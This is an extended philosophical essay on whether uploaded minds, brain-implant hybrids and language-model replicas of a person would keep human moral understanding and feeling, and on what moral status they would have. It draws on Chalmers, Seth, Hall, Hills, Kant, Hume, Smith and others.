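# The ethical status of uploaded minds and human-machine hybrids

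## Uploads, hybrids and human moral heritage

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind to computer hardware by scanning the brain in enough detail to build and run a working model of it. A less drastic proposal is to join machine parts to a living brain. Philosophers and engineers have long asked whether the resulting beings would be conscious, and whether they would be the same people as before. They also ask what would happen to a person's moral heritage, meaning their evolved moral instincts and learned moral rules, and how others should treat a being that had kept it or lost it. Nobody has uploaded a human being, so the evidence is indirect and comes from philosophical argument, models of animal brains, software that imitates particular people, patients with brain damage or brain implants, experiments and surveys.

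### One person in three versions

Imagine a hospital pharmacist called Ingrid. Years ago she found that a friend on the night shift was stealing morphine meant for patients. She reported the friend, who lost her job. Ingrid thinks she did the right thing, still feels bad about it, and has never written about it.

In the first version of Ingrid's future, a laboratory records her brain's activity while she is alive. After she dies, it preserves her brain, slices it and images the slices. It uses the images to reconstruct her connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, and runs a model of the whole brain on a computer. The result is an upload, a particular person's mind running on a computer as a copy of that person's brain. In the second version, Ingrid lives on with an implant and can use her phone to turn down the distress she feels at other people's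 suffering. She is now a hybrid, a being whose thinking depends on both living brain tissue and machine parts. In the third, a company trains a language model on her emails, messages and diary. The result is a replica, software that answers as Ingrid would but is made without copying her brain.

The upload and the replica might give the same answers to most questions but reach them differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal workings. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the internal causal workings at some chosen level of biological detail.

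Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model picks up the writer's style and opinions and does well on subjects the diary covers. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. Ingrid's replica has the same problem with the stolen morphine. It may well produce a sensible opinion about thefts from hospitals, but it lacks the episode that shaped her own. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect such a model to fail in novel situations, which is a serious weakness in moral matters because so many moral problems arise in a form that nobody has written about. The diary case is a thought experiment, however, and how well real replicas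 do has to be measured.

Most of the difficulties specific to uploads come from the words "at some chosen level", because nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. Neurons and their connections might suffice, or the model might also need hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or even the rest of the body. The survey's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a minimum: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing fine enough to follow nerve impulses. A model that meets this minimum is only a candidate, because how closely it matches the original brain must be measured separately. Work on human brains was nowhere near this minimum in 2025. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole,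 and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey, so a model could meet their minimum without showing whether Ingrid's scruples had been preserved.

Hybrids are closer than uploads to existing medicine. *HYBRIDMINDS* (2024), a summary of a Berlin conference on intelligent neural implants, describes a "hybrid mind" as a seamless merger of a biological cognitive system with an artificial one. The definition used here is looser and requires only dependence on both. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, sends electrical pulses into particular brain regions through implanted electrodes, and adaptive versions adjust the stimulation in response to brain activity in real time. Ingrid's imagined device differs because she adjusts it herself.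 The philosopher Fred Gilbert told the conference that patients' control over a device affects how they experience it. Companies are also planning implants for people with no medical need. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) want such products held back until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind.

### Hall's ethical instinct

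Whether any of these versions keeps Ingrid's morality depends on what a human morality consists of. J. Storrs Hall gives an account of this in *Ethics for Machines* (2000). Hall writes mainly about robots and mentions uploads only in a list of beings that a future society might contain, but the account applies fairly readily to uploads too.

Hall observes that most people care little for moral philosophy. They absorb moral rules much as they absorb the grammar of their first language, and apply them with as little reflection. Languages vary only within limits that the human brain imposes, and Hall proposes that the same is true of moral codes. People are born with an "ethical instinct" that disposes them to learn some moral code and broadly limits which codes they can learn, while their society supplies the code itself. If no adequate code is available, the instinct can generate a workable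 new one, much as children who grow up hearing a makeshift pidgin turn it into a full language.

Hall explains how evolution could have produced such an instinct even though moral rules often require people to act against their own interests. In situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. A group whose members follow a rule against cheating avoids this outcome. Rules can also protect people from long-term effects of their actions that they do not understand. If the rules did more good than harm on average, genes for following rules and punishing those who break them could spread. The rules could start out almost at random. Groups with useful ones grew, conquered their neighbours or attracted imitators, so moral codes evolved along with the societies that held them.

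On Hall's account, any moral code will contain some rules that never helped anyone much and merely came along with the rest. The theory also requires people to feel that some acts are deeply and universally wrong, because a rule they experienced as an arbitrary convention would not survive generations of temptation.

A copy of Ingrid would then need more than her opinions. It would need the capacity to learn moral rules, or it would be stuck with the ones she held on the day of the scan. It would also need the code she had learned, which covers controlled drugs and what one owes a friend, and the feelings that motivated her to follow it even when breaking a rule would be convenient. The replica has at most a record of the parts of her code that she put into words. The upload might have everything, though the feelings look the most doubtful. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models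 still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that shapes how circuits work. If guilt depends on that signalling, an upload modelled without it might know every rule that Ingrid knew and feel no motivation to follow any of them. The hybrid starts with all of her heritage and can adjust part of it. Hall remarks in passing that people who can edit their own biology would do well to have a scientific understanding of ethics.

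Hall reports no experiments. The argument for a special moral faculty is that rules learned in the ordinary way could not hold out against self-interest. This is plausible but hasty, because upbringing, habit and fear of punishment might keep people following the rules without any dedicated instinct. The dispute matters less for copying a mind than it might seem, since someone who learned her morals by general intelligence alone would still have a capacity to learn, a moral code and feelings attached to it, and a copy would need to include all of these.

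The sharpest objection, to a different part of the theory, comes from Peter Voss, whose *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* accuses Hall of confusing description with prescription. Hall does move from the description that the codes which spread were those that made societies vigorous to the prescription that people ought to follow such codes, or that vigour is what makes a code good. His essay equates the general good with the "fitness or dynamism" of a society, and concludes that it is probably moral for corporations to exist because Western societies became more dynamic once they had them. Voss complains that Hall neither clearly defines nor justifies this goal. He also holds that Hall mischaracterises the ethical instinct, condemns self-interest and common sense, and overlooks the importance of intelligence and consciousness to morality. The critique is a single paragraph and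 lists these faults without arguing for them.

Voss is right, at least about description and prescription. Hall counts military power among the signs that a society is prospering, so a moral code that made its followers good at conquest would score well. Hall's insistence that some codes are better than others raises the question of what they are better at. The objection leaves the descriptive half of the theory intact but changes the meaning of success, because an accurate copy of a morality need not be a good morality. A perfect upload would carry Ingrid's prejudices as faithfully as her honesty.

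### Understanding, disposition and conduct

Suppose Ingrid's upload, now managing the pharmacy's stock, detects another theft and reports it. Ingrid would have done the same, but the act alone does not show that her morality has survived.

One thing to look for is moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong and being able to apply the reason to new cases. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes it as a set of abilities. For example, suppose Ingrid should report her friend because patients are going without pain relief. To understand why, she must accept both the claim and the reason for it, and be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She must be able to draw the conclusion from the fact about the patients, and to work back to that fact from the conclusion. She must also be able to do both in similar but not identical cases, such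 as seeing that she should report a surgeon who operates drunk and saying why.

A being could have a long list of correct moral verdicts and still lack most of the understanding behind them. Hills argues that one person can pass moral knowledge to another by telling, whereas understanding usually takes practice. She connects this to Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's act has moral worth, which requires doing the right thing for the right reasons. In Hills's view, giving correct change purely because a trusted adviser said so also lacks moral worth, however good the motive. By that standard, an upload that reported thefts only because its operators had told it to would be acting rightly, but its acts would lack moral worth.

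Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience in reaching it. The objection has some force for uploads and replicas. Ingrid learned something about loyalty by informing on a friend. An upload might remember doing so, while a replica without any such experience might conceivably pass every one of Hills's tests. Hills's account does have a practical advantage, since an examiner could test for each ability in turn.

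Moral understanding does not guarantee good behaviour. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a desperately needed medicine and raise its price. The manager can explain why this would be wrong, but he gives the fact no weight and goes ahead. In a second version, he concludes that he should not do it but does it anyway because he cannot resist the profit. Dishaw argues that the first manager has a gap in his moral understanding as well as bad motives, since he fails to see how the wrongness of an act bears on what to do. The second manager sees this and fails only in his motivation.

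If the second manager is habitually like this, he lacks a moral disposition, which is a lasting tendency to feel, choose or act in a morally relevant way, such as reluctance to harm. The two managers' conduct, meaning what they actually do, is identical. Ingrid, with her implant turned down, might also let a theft pass, but for another reason. She knows it is wrong and would normally act on that knowledge, but this evening she feels nothing. These cases cannot be told apart by a test of behaviour alone, and both managers and Ingrid would get full marks on a test that only required them to explain why the act is wrong.

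A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does, while a moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake. Most adults are both, and a newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. Hall notes that people have always been the only moral agents and the main objects of moral responsibility, but treats agency as a matter of degree. Children have limited rights and reduced responsibilities, which shift continuously between infancy and the late teens. Hall also asks whether it would be cruel to beat a machine that had the mental level of a dog and showed the same pain when hurt. That question is about whether the machine is a moral patient, which doesn't depend on its ability to tell right from wrong.

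### Likeness, identity and the three questions

Philosophers who write about uploading often ask whether the upload would be Ingrid or only somebody very like her. Her moral heritage can pass to the upload in either case. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation would be indistinguishable from the original brain and would inherit the person's traits, then continue separately, shaped by its own experiences. On that assumption, if the laboratory ran Ingrid's scan on two computers, both beings would have her reluctance to lie and her lingering guilt. They could not both be Ingrid, but each would have her morality as fully as the other, so an upload can inherit her morality just by being similar enough to her. Remaining the same person, however, does not guarantee similarity. Most people would say that Ingrid with the implant is still Ingrid, but after ten years of adjusting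 it she might share less of her old conscience than a new upload would.

The subject divides into three questions. The first is whether the transfer preserves morality. For an upload, this depends on whether the scan and the model capture Ingrid's understanding and dispositions, and for a replica, on whether her words alone could convey them. The answer also depends partly on whether one accepts functionalism, the view that mental states depend on causal organisation regardless of the material, or its rival, biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on properties of living matter. The hybrid undergoes no transfer, so the question in her case is whether the implant changes her morality.

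Uploads and hybrids might not keep the human morality they start with. The values of ordinary people and populations change gradually over time, which is usually called value drift. Uploads and hybrids might drift faster or further, since both would have ways of changing themselves that nobody has had before.

Other questions are what people owe the being as a moral patient and what it must answer for as a moral agent, perhaps including what the original person did before the scan. One of these answers can change without the other. Ingrid's upload might leave the laboratory with her conscience intact and lose it within a year. If it could still suffer, other people would still have duties towards it, however badly it behaved.

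## Would a copied mind understand right and wrong?

Suppose everything in Ingrid's brain that affected her thinking has a counterpart in the laboratory's computer. A functionalist would expect the upload to have her mind, including her grasp of right and wrong, while a biological naturalist would expect a machine that talks as she did but experiences nothing. The best-known argument for the functionalist side is about consciousness rather than morality, but the case for an upload's morality can be built on the same foundations.

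### One neuron at a time

*Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) retells a thought experiment by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a surgeon removes a patient's brain while she is awake. Instruments monitor the top layer of neurons until a computer can mimic it, and the computer then takes over that layer's work. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon cuts the layer away and starts on the next. By the end the skull is empty and, Moravec thought, the mind is running on the computer. The patient's reassurances are weak evidence, though, because if the computer does exactly what the missing layers did, she will say she feels fine whether or not she does.

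In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) offers an argument that does not rely on her word. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and inputs, and outputs depend on states. It does not depend on what the system is made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation, and are in corresponding states, in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers claims that functional isomorphs have exactly the same kinds of experience.

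To defend the claim, he supposes that it is false. There could then be a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, which he calls Robot, that feels nothing. He then imagines replacing the person's neurons one by one with chips that receive and send the same electrical and chemical signals as the neurons did, until the person has become a copy of Robot. Behaviour stays the same throughout, but the series starts with rich experience and ends with none, so experience must either vanish at a single step or fade along the way.

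If consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced by a chip, that neuron would make the difference between full experience and none, and switching between the neuron and its chip could turn the person's consciousness on and off. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains such a jump. If the crucial step replaced something larger than a neuron, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides it into ten smaller steps and asks again whether consciousness vanishes at one of them, until either the change is gradual or consciousness depends on one minute component.

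The remaining possibility is that experience fades along the series. Chalmers imagines someone halfway along it, called Joe, who is watching a basketball game. Joe says the players' shirts are bright red and yellow, grumbles about the noise and complains of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only a washed-out pink, a distant rumble and a slight twinge. His reasoning is unimpaired, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. People do sometimes make mistakes on this scale, such as blind patients who insist they can see, but their reasoning is impaired. Chalmers finds Joe so implausible that he rejects the idea that experience fades, and concludes that Robot was conscious all along.

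A companion argument deals with the possibility that silicon changes the character of experience without removing it. Chalmers imagines a backup circuit of chips in his own head, with a switch between it and the neurons it duplicates. If the chips produced blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour he saw when looking at an apple, but he would never notice. For an upload, the replacement parts can be computer processes that communicate with the remaining brain by radio. Replacing the last neuron produces a full upload, which Chalmers concludes would be conscious in the way the original person was.

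Chalmers presents all this as an argument from plausibility. Anyone may still believe that Joe is possible, but they must accept the implausible consequences. The philosopher John Searle described the halfway stage differently. In his version, the patient realises with horror that she is going blind, tries to cry out, and hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could account for the horror, because the surviving neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips are horrified. This seems right if a new belief, such as her realisation that she is going blind, requires some change in how the brain is working.

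*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* offers another reply, which assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a holistic structure. If consciousness belongs to the activity of a large network as a whole, and if it has borderline cases, then the series might pass through a stretch where there is no fact about whether anyone is conscious. The series might then never include a case like Joe's, in which someone is definitely conscious and definitely mistaken. This reply assumes less than Searle's, though it still depends on a substantial and uncertain assumption about how brains produce experience.

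### From experience to morality

Suppose a brain state's role determines which belief it is. Ingrid's belief that stealing from patients is wrong is then defined by what caused it, what she infers from it, and what it leads her to do. Her upload has a state with the same role, so it has the same belief. The same reasoning applies to the considerations Ingrid treats as reasons and the reluctance that stops her from doing harm. It also applies to the capacity to learn new moral rules, which Hall thought inborn, because a functional organisation includes the rules by which states change in response to experience. Hills's tests of moral understanding are tests of ability, so an isomorph of Ingrid would pass every test that she could pass.

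One could accept that the upload has Ingrid's moral beliefs without taking a view on Joe's case, but his case matters to whether the upload feels guilty. If guilt is partly an experience, the functionalist needs Chalmers's further conclusion that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences.

The arguments depend mainly on three premises. The first is that a functional isomorph of Ingrid is possible and that the laboratory has made one, which Chalmers openly assumes. The second is that beliefs and motives consist in their causal roles. The third, which the argument about feeling needs, is that a rational being cannot be as deluded about its own experience as Joe would have to be. Critics have focused on the claim that an isomorph is possible, perhaps because it is the easiest to attack with facts about brains.

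### What a chip cannot do

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the replacement argument fails at the first step. Engineers designed computers with a clean division between software and hardware, but in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that evolution had no reason to separate what a brain does from what it is. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism. A perfect replacement for such a neuron would also need a metabolism, which silicon is poorly suited to provide.

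The point has persuaded people who do not share Seth's view of consciousness. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that very different materials could support consciousness, but they agree that the replacement argument fails here. Small differences in the length of a nerve fibre alter the timing of signals. Nitric oxide drifts through cell membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and glial cells affect how neurons behave. A device that responded to all of this as a neuron does would probably have to be a neuron.

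Chalmers can answer that if silicon cannot duplicate what neurons do, then silicon isomorphs do not exist, and his principle, which is only about isomorphs, remains true. But the principle would then be no use to Ingrid. A better answer might be that the objection applies more to a chip surrounded by living tissue than to a finished upload. The chip has to deal with real waste and real nitric oxide. In a fully simulated brain, these are simulated too, so the model only needs to calculate their effects. However, Chalmers's reason for thinking the finished upload conscious relied on the half-replaced brain. If nobody could ever be in Joe's position, the absurdity of Joe's case is weaker evidence that the upload is conscious.

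Seth would still object to the finished upload, because in his view a simulated brain need not produce consciousness, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Chalmers uses the same example to argue that some properties, such as being wet, depend on the material, while others depend only on organisation, so that a simulated computer really is a computer. Both accept this distinction, but they disagree about which kind of property consciousness is, and the rainstorm example doesn't settle that question.

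Seth's alternative to computation is the living body. He favours a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Its most basic predictions are about the body, because its first job is to keep things like heart rate and blood oxygen within the limits needed for survival. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside, which would explain why they feel good or bad, as though things are going well or badly for the creature. This regulation extends down into the chemistry of each cell and may be inseparable from it.

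If that is correct, feelings that matter to morality, such as guilt, compassion and dread, would be among the least likely things to survive a move to a computer, because they would be tied more closely than arithmetic or grammar to staying alive. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument, that he might be wrong and that biological naturalism remains a minority view (surveys find philosophers divided). *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) presents the case to academic readers, and some of the replies question his limits on which systems could be conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, takes the position seriously but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as one reason to doubt that anyone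 can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

Seth's connection between emotion and bodily regulation is the part of his case that a functionalist could most easily adopt. Regulating a heart rate is a function, so if compassion is built on it, Ingrid's upload might need a good model of her body. Seth would answer that a simulated heart keeps nobody alive. He would then need to show that this makes compassion impossible, rather than only removing the reason it evolved.

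### The body and the brain's chemistry

Hauskeller (2012) raises four doubts about uploading in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*. An accurate copy of a brain might produce no experience, or experience unlike the original's. The resulting self might be somebody else. Even if all went well, people would have trouble recognising themselves in the result. The last doubt bears most directly on morality. Hauskeller observes that every self anyone has ever met has a body and deals with the world and other selves through it. He thinks an upload would be at best a "stripped-down, rudimentary self" that would be hard to love or even to hate.

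Hauskeller also thinks that arguments from gradual change are always fallacious. He criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who imagined a man called Jack replacing his body with machinery piece by piece and asked when he would stop being Jack. Hauskeller compares this process to cooling water, which stays liquid degree after degree and then freezes. Jack's self might similarly survive many replacements and then disappear.

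This is a fair reply to Kurzweil. It is less effective against Chalmers, who accepts that small changes might add up to a large one but gives a separate reason for thinking the intermediate cases impossible. Freezing is also not the kind of jump that sudden disappearance would require, since a freezing pond is partly ice for a while. Hauskeller is more convincing when he says that philosophers cannot settle the matter by reasoning alone, but his suggestion that somebody should build an emulation and see is too hopeful. Both sides would predict that the emulation would report being conscious, as any isomorph of a conscious person would, so its report would not decide between them.

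Mandelbaum (2022) makes a more technical attack in *Everything and More*, questioning whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce a person's psychology. He finds the objection from embodiment weak, because engineers who could copy an entire brain could presumably also give it artificial senses, limbs and some objects to handle. This answers the claim that a mind needs a body to act through, but not Seth's claim that it needs a living body to look after.

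Mandelbaum's main worry is that a wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that alter how neurons behave. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, such chemicals can modulate every neuron and every synapse. They can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. Sedatives calm people, probably without altering any connections, and testosterone, which the diagram also omits, helps predict aggression.

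Two brains with identical wiring could therefore belong to a patient person and a violent one. Functionalists can respond by describing the brain at the level of molecules instead of neurons, and Mandelbaum thinks this may be their best response. But it removes one of the main attractions of brain emulation, which was that engineers could copy a mind without recording or understanding everything in it. He thinks emulation would be unfeasible for the foreseeable future if it required detail down to individual molecules.

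The need for very detailed emulations doesn't by itself show that a mind is more than computation. Seth thinks it suggests this, so he sees a contradiction in the hopes of people who want such emulations. But a weather forecaster also needs detail to get the calculation right, and a mind might be a calculation that is sensitive to its chemistry. The chemical evidence is strong evidence against uploads that leave out much of this detail, but it has little bearing on perfect ones.

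Mandelbaum reports one experiment that Ned Block and others have used against functionalism. Volunteers glimpse twelve letters in three rows of four. They can name only three or four letters in total, but if a cue then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they consciously see all twelve letters but can use only a few, and therefore that being conscious of something cannot consist in its being available for report and reasoning. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Even if Block is right, he has refuted only theories that identify consciousness with one particular function. An isomorph of a volunteer would also have all the machinery that holds the unreported letters, so the experiment is not evidence against Chalmers's more demanding version of functionalism.

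### Consciousness on other planets

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) abandon the neuron-replacement argument and defend consciousness in other materials on different grounds. They extend to minds the astronomers' working assumption that the Earth has no privileged position in the universe. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals, whether or not it feels anything. If there are many such species and humans are among the very few that are conscious, then humans have been inexplicably lucky, and we should not assume such luck without evidence.

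They assume that at least a thousand such species exist at some time in the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. This is cautious, since the median estimate in a survey of scientists was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. The species probably differ in chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but thousands of other sets would have worked about as well, and life on a world with sulphuric acid instead of water might use silicon compounds widely. If even a fifth of the thousand species are conscious, it would be strange for all two hundred to share human chemistry.

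One might reply that our luck in being conscious needs no explanation, because only a conscious being could wonder about it. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer by counting any behaviourally sophisticated creature as an observer, conscious or not. Their argument survives under that definition, but a critic could reject the definition, and I doubt that astronomical evidence would change the critic's mind.

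Pober and Schwitzgebel argue only that some kind of consciousness can exist in other materials, and they grant that a humanlike kind may need humanlike biology. They disagree about computer chips. Pober would assume that chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude them. This leaves open the possibility, which neither Chalmers nor Seth favours, that Ingrid's upload would have experiences quite unlike hers but still use her words for them. It would be sincere when it spoke of guilt, but it might be feeling something she would not have recognised.

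In their argument about mimicry, Schwitzgebel and Pober withdraw the benefit of the doubt from any system whose humanlike behaviour is best explained by its designers' wish to reproduce the outward signs of a mind for an audience. Ingrid's replica fits that description. Her upload apparently does not, because the laboratory copied the causes of her behaviour, which then produced the behaviour. If the upload expressed remorse, its words would therefore be better evidence of remorse than the same words from the replica, though still far from conclusive.

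### An upload that feels nothing

Suppose that the upload is running the pharmacy's stockroom and finds that a technician has been replacing patients' morphine with salt water. It feels nothing at any point, but it explains to the director that this is wrong because people fresh from surgery are in pain, cannot check what is in the drip, and trusted the hospital. When the director asks about a nurse who waters down vaccines, the upload sees that the point about trust still applies although nobody is in pain yet.

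This could happen in two ways. If the copy is perfect and Seth is right about consciousness, the upload will behave just as Ingrid would have. This "full copy" will hesitate, say that it feels sick about the whole thing, and report the technician anyway. If the laboratory instead left out the brain's chemistry, the upload might say, accurately, that it feels nothing about the affair. This "flat copy" may not be inclined to act on what it says is right, like those patients with brain damage who know moral rules and break them.

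Mandelbaum suspects that wanting something always involves feeling a certain way. If so, an upload without feeling would have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs either, because part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. He fears that such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. That fear is reasonable for the flat copy, but it cannot be true of the full copy, which by definition does whatever Ingrid would do. The full copy must either have desires that it does not feel or have something else that guides its actions just as desires would.

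Immanuel Kant's ethics offers the most obvious defence of an unfeeling moral agent. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for other people. The man still helps them, purely from duty, and Kant says his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. On this view, moral requirements come from reason and bind every rational being. If the flat copy reports the technician because it sees that it must, its coldness is no defect and might even make its motive easier to recognise.

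The grieving man in Kant's example has lost his sympathy, but not every kind of feeling. Kant thought that recognising a duty produces a feeling he called respect for the moral law, and he later wrote that a human being with no moral feeling would be morally dead. A strict Kantian might therefore be less willing to accept a copy without feelings as a moral agent than the example suggests. For the rationalist's argument to work, reason must be able to move the upload to act, whether or not any feeling comes with it.

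David Hume denied that reason alone could tell us right from wrong. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that someone who examines a murder will find certain motives, actions and facts, but will not find its wrongness until they notice their own disapproval. People can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason cannot make them want it. On this account, the flat copy knows what Ingrid condemned and can predict what other people will condemn, but it makes no moral judgements of its own.

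The full copy is a harder case for Hume because it has a state that does everything disapproval does without being felt. Hume allowed that some passions are so calm that people know them mainly by their effects, and a modern follower could argue from this that the effects are enough. Hume himself would probably have rejected that argument, because he counted the passions among the things a mind experiences.

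In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith gives feelings a more complex role. He argues that people judge one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place and seeing whether their own feelings would match. They judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would react. An upload that felt nothing could not make this comparison. Yet Smith also noticed that people with weak feelings often behave well because they follow general rules that grew out of earlier approval and disapproval. Someone who feels little gratitude can still treat a benefactor properly. The flat copy inherited many such rules from Ingrid, who did have the feelings. It might behave well for years by following them, then go wrong in a situation Ingrid had never faced because it would have no emotional reaction to make it reconsider.

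Smith's account seems to fit the case best. Both copies pass Hills's tests, and they surely understand something about why the technician did wrong. But one of the reasons they give is that the patients are in pain, and neither copy feels pain. Chalmers recalls Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red. Similarly, an unfeeling upload would not know what it is like to suffer. People born unable to feel physical pain can still be decent and perceptive, but they have felt grief and fear. The upload would have felt none of these, so it probably would not grasp what was so bad about the patients' night as well as Ingrid did.

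The flat copy is more alarming than the full copy for anyone working with uploads, because it could give excellent answers at an interview and then do nothing when a patient needed help. Any defect in the full copy would never show in its behavior.

### A changed nature and a changed ethics

Ingrid with her implant is still a living woman, so most of these doubts do not apply to her, but a different argument does. In *Technological Transcendence*, Blake suggests that people who acquire machine parts might be subject to a different ethics. Blake points out that how a human being should act differs from how a dog or a chair should act, and followers of Aristotle, Kant and the utilitarians would all agree. Ethics is therefore relative to human nature. If enough machinery changed someone's nature, it could change what that person ought to do.

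Blake accepts that a person with an artificial leg is as human as before, but does not say how much machinery would change that. The larger difficulty is that the phrase "relative to human nature" is ambiguous. It might mean that the same principles require different things of creatures with different needs and abilities, which is true but a modest claim. For example, a person who can breathe under water may have a duty to rescue a drowning child when others do not. The phrase could also mean that a different kind of creature answers to different principles altogether. The comparison with dogs does not support this second reading, since dogs have no duties because they cannot grasp any, and Ingrid can.

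The three schools also agree less than Blake suggests. Kant expressly refused to base morality on human nature and held that its basic law applies to all rational beings, so it would bind a hybrid who could reason. A utilitarian would ask what makes the hybrid and others suffer or flourish, and the same principle might give different answers for different bodies. Only the Aristotelian, for whom the virtues are the qualities that make a human life go well, has to take the stronger claim seriously. Even then, when Ingrid turns down her distress, she might be a good specimen of a new kind of creature or a human being who is making herself worse, and the argument gives no way to decide which.

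The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a related problem about the decision to change. Suppose courage and loyalty count as virtues in a human being but would not in a cyborg. Someone deciding whether to become a cyborg has only human standards to judge by, and by those standards the new life may make no sense. Blake answers with Richard Volkman's claim that it is human nature to try to exceed human limits, so the wish to become something else is itself a human reason. This shows that a person could have a motive for changing, but not that the motive is a good one. Blake also suggests that the change is inevitable, which does not follow from people wanting it.

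Gerdes, in *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, is more interested in what would happen between humans and cyborgs. She criticizes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expected cyborgs to have morals of their own, for raising the dilemmas without a framework for dealing with them. Human beings have always had similar bodies and the same vulnerability to injury, illness and dependence on others, and she thinks this helps them reach a common understanding of what is good. If some people stopped being vulnerable in these ways, they might lose part of that understanding, or lose the patience to listen to those who still had it.

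Gerdes proposes to examine the problem using John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The veil could also hide whether they would be human or hybrid, which would give them good reason to protect whichever group came off worse. But Rawls assumed that people would have roughly similar powers, so that none could dominate the rest. Hybrids with much greater powers might see no reason to go behind the veil, and the thought experiment does not give them one.

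Ingrid's case suggests a limit to how far her ethics could change. Her implant alters what she feels when a patient is in pain, and over time it might alter what she cares about. But it doesn't change the patients' need for morphine, which was always the main reason not to let anyone steal it.

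## What uploads and hybrids would be owed and answerable for

Ingrid has duties to patients however her mind is built. Whether the hospital owes her anything in return is harder to settle, at least if she is an upload. Suppose the upload costs more to run than a human manager's salary, and the hospital's director proposes to delete it at the end of the month. If the upload can lose anything at all, it would lose everything, whereas a human employee made redundant would lose a job.

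### The case for equal standing

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider two attributes that might give a being moral status, their term for being a moral patient. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain, and sapience is a set of higher abilities, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. A machine that was only sentient would have a moral status like a mouse's, while one that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have the same status as a human being.

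Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They defend it by analogy with racism, since the difference between silicon and carbon seems no more important in itself than a difference in skin colour. Under a companion principle, how a being came to exist does not affect its moral status either. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend this to designed minds.

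Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) reach a similar conclusion in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. Some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they deserve similar consideration. A Kantian can take the relevant property to be reason, and a utilitarian can take it to be the capacity for pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza require only that it be psychological or social, so a being's body matters when it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others.

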